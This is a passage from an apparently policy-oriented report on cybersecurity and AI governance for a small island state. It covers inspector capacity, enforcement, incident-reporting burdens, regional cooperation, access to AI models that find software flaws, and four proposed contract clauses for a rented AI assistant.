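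The evidence is strongest on the need to verify compliance. US health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves, but found widespread failures to comply when they began auditing a sample. Defence contractors also vouched for their own security, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor login and managed software flaws badly. In the electricity industry, shared standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them until a 2005 law made penalties possible.

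Large countries run short of inspectors too. The number of US health investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. The law they enforce covers more than a million organisations. Delays in another programme, which approves cloud services for federal use, led some agencies to use uncertified services.

A rule can either prescribe a particular control or set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. Prescriptive rules are easier to understand and check, but they can encourage staff to comply without thinking about security. Goals suit varied sites better, but they require an operator with the skills to write a security plan and a regulator with the skills to judge it.

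Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach protects best, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were. Their evidence is more about what makes organisations comply than about what stops intruders.

### Whether the island could enforce its rules

The island has few inspectors but also few organisations to inspect. If two specialists each spent 30 working days a year on each of the power company, the telecom company, the computing agency and the hospital, the inspections would take 240 person-days. Three specialists work about 660 days a year between them, so they could inspect all four organisations annually in just over a third of their time. By comparison, the American health investigators had more than 16,000 organisations each when their number was lowest.

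Expertise and independence are harder to supply. The same three inspectors would have to understand pumps, cloud contracts and neural networks, and they may have friends or former colleagues at the companies they inspect. Exchanging inspectors with a neighbouring state for a few weeks a year would help with both problems.

Enforcement is the weakest element. The regulator cannot close the only power company, and customers may pay any fine through their bills. RAND found that regulators seldom use their harshest penalties and usually give an organisation time to correct its failings. The island could also give operators time, while publishing each operator's results and holding that operator's directors to a repair plan with deadlines.

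None of this would influence a foreign AI provider, because the island's contract is tiny to it. EU members have more power because a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about a general-purpose model can ask the EU's AI Office to enforce access. The office must then supply any relevant information within 30 days, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This procedure is open to Malta and Estonia but not to small states outside the EU.

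### Protection or paperwork

The case for binding rules is especially strong where an operator has no competitors. Customers cannot leave the island's power company after a breach, so the company has little commercial reason to spend more on security. A legal duty would help its security team get money from the directors. Mandatory incident reporting could also protect other organisations. If the telecom company reported a malicious software package in the morning, the hospital could remove it that afternoon. Voluntary reporting seems unlikely to achieve this, because Caribbean organisations often keep incidents to themselves.

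Opponents point out that the people who write the reports are often the same people who keep intruders out. Narayan (2026), in *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0*, cites OECD research showing that reporting burdens and shortages of specialists put small states at a disadvantage when they manage reforms. In the United States, smaller health providers had trouble completing legally required risk assessments. In the preamble to NIS2, EU legislators ask states to ensure that reporting does not take staff away from handling the incident (*NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*).

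A rough calculation suggests that incident reports are a smaller burden than routine paperwork, which continues even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the early warning takes two hours and the 72-hour report takes ten. Three people working 12 hours a day have 108 hours in those three days, so the reports take 11% of their time. If one law requires 400 hours of documentation a year and the team works 4,800 hours, the documentation takes 8% of the year's work. Separate laws on cybersecurity, data protection and AI, each with its own forms, could take 25%.

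The island should therefore have a few binding rules that inspectors can check by watching staff work. Inspectors could ask staff to restore last month's forecasting model on a spare computer, plan an evening's generation without the model, and disconnect the assistant. Staff need this practice anyway, and they cannot pass by writing a policy. Every regulator should accept the same incident form. The paperwork is still a strong reason not to require a full set of technical documents for every minor AI tool.

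### Help from neighbours and larger states

NIS2 allows EU response teams to help teams in other countries but does not oblige them to. Australian specialists helped Vanuatu and Tonga after both were attacked, and the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network connects government response teams across the region. Visiting specialists still need legal permission to enter a network and someone local who can explain it. The island can arrange both beforehand, along with emergency accounts that stay locked until the visitors arrive.

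A shared regional team could respond sooner. Suppose ten states pay for one team, and each has a 10% chance a year of an attack that occupies the team for a month. If the attacks are independent, a given attack has about a 14% chance of overlapping with one on another state. But if all ten states use the same compromised software, they could all need the team in the same week. Their agreement to share the team could give hospitals and water services priority.

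Shareef recommends that small states also bargain together, through bodies such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. Five states that each spend $200,000 a year on an AI service would still spend only $1 million together, which is little to a global provider. The more certain benefit is that one good lawyer could negotiate for all five. Each state should remain free to choose a different provider.

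Small states can also rely on larger states' audits. Shareef argues that no island nation of a few hundred thousand people will ever audit a leading model alone. A foreign audit could cover the provider's data centres and staff, but it would not reveal if the island's helpdesk had permission to read every patient's record. The island's own inspectors should concentrate on local settings like this.

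### Who gets AI that finds software flaws

AI models can now find unknown software flaws, so defenders with early access to the models can fix the flaws before attackers find them. Officials in two British pilots used leading models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro.

AI companies largely decide who gets these tools first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 unnamed organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). OpenAI gave its own cyber model to the European Commission and offered it to verified defenders. In November 2026 Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for a newer version, Mythos 5.2, but a small utility may not qualify.

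The case for narrow access is that a model that finds a flaw can also help someone exploit it, and every extra user has an account that a thief could steal. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports the opposing view from a panel of specialists. Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast said private companies should not decide alone who gets access, and called for a public, transparent process so that important defenders are not left out. Daniel Castro, who heads a technology think tank, expected America's adversaries to have similar tools within months. If he is right, making defenders wait for access would bring little benefit.

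Access alone would do little for a small operator. Garg noted that staff also have to confirm each finding, decide which matter most and install the fixes. Suppose a model reports 300 flaws in the power company's systems, and each takes five hours to check, fix and test. A team that can spare 30 hours a week would need 50 weeks to complete the 1,500 hours of work, and a thief who stole the list in the meantime would know where the company is vulnerable. AI can write many of the fixes, but staff would still have to test them and plan outages on the control network.

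Many of the flaws would also be in products that only the supplier can repair. The island would probably gain more if the makers of its pumps, network equipment and AI software had early access and sent it tested updates. A regional team could use the same tools on programs that small states have written themselves, such as the helpdesk's gateway.

Chatham House advises middle powers to coordinate with one another, because siding with the United States or China does not guarantee access in a crisis. The US order of June 2026 supports this warning, since it cut off a South Korean government agency. Coordination could have helped governments share alternative tools and findings, though it could not have reversed the order.

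### Four clauses for the island's contract

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, companies that break this rule can be fined. AI companies that sell in Europe will therefore have to prepare such terms, and the island can ask for similar ones. The government computing agency could propose these four clauses for its rented assistant.

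| Subject | Proposed clause | How the agency could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | The provider records every access to the agency's data and settings by its staff, subcontractors and software. It keeps the records unaltered for 12 months and sends the agency a copy daily. | Ask the provider's support staff to open a test record, then look for the entry the next day |
| Incident notice | The provider telephones the agency within 24 hours of learning that an intruder may have affected its data, credentials or answers. It sends a written account within 72 hours. | Hold an unannounced drill each year, using the emergency number |
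| Exit | After a serious breach or a five-day suspension, the agency may leave without penalty. The provider returns its data in a common format within seven days, continues the service for 90 days if the law allows, and then deletes its copies. | Export the data every three months and load it into the second provider's system |
| Audit | Each year, and after a serious incident, the provider supplies a full independent audit of the service. It answers written questions within 30 days and admits an auditor chosen jointly by its small-state customers. | Check that the audit covers the right service, data centres and dates |

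The 24-hour limit matters because any legal deadline for the agency starts only when it learns of the incident. If the provider discovers an intruder at 9 am on Monday and takes 24 hours to tell the agency, and the agency takes another 24 to warn the regulator, the regulator knows by Wednesday morning. If the provider takes 72 hours, the regulator may not know until Friday. The provider can take the full 72 hours to report a theft of weights that does not affect the island's service.

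The exit clause cannot override a foreign government's order, which is why it includes the words "if the law allows". The agency therefore needs its own recent copy of the data. A provider may also refuse to give one small customer daily logs or to let an auditor visit. The agency could then accept weekly logs and a standard audit report.

Someone on the island also has to check the logs the provider sends, but nobody has time to read thousands of entries a day. A program should therefore compare each visit by the provider's staff with the agency's open support requests, so that an employee needs to look only at visits that match no request.
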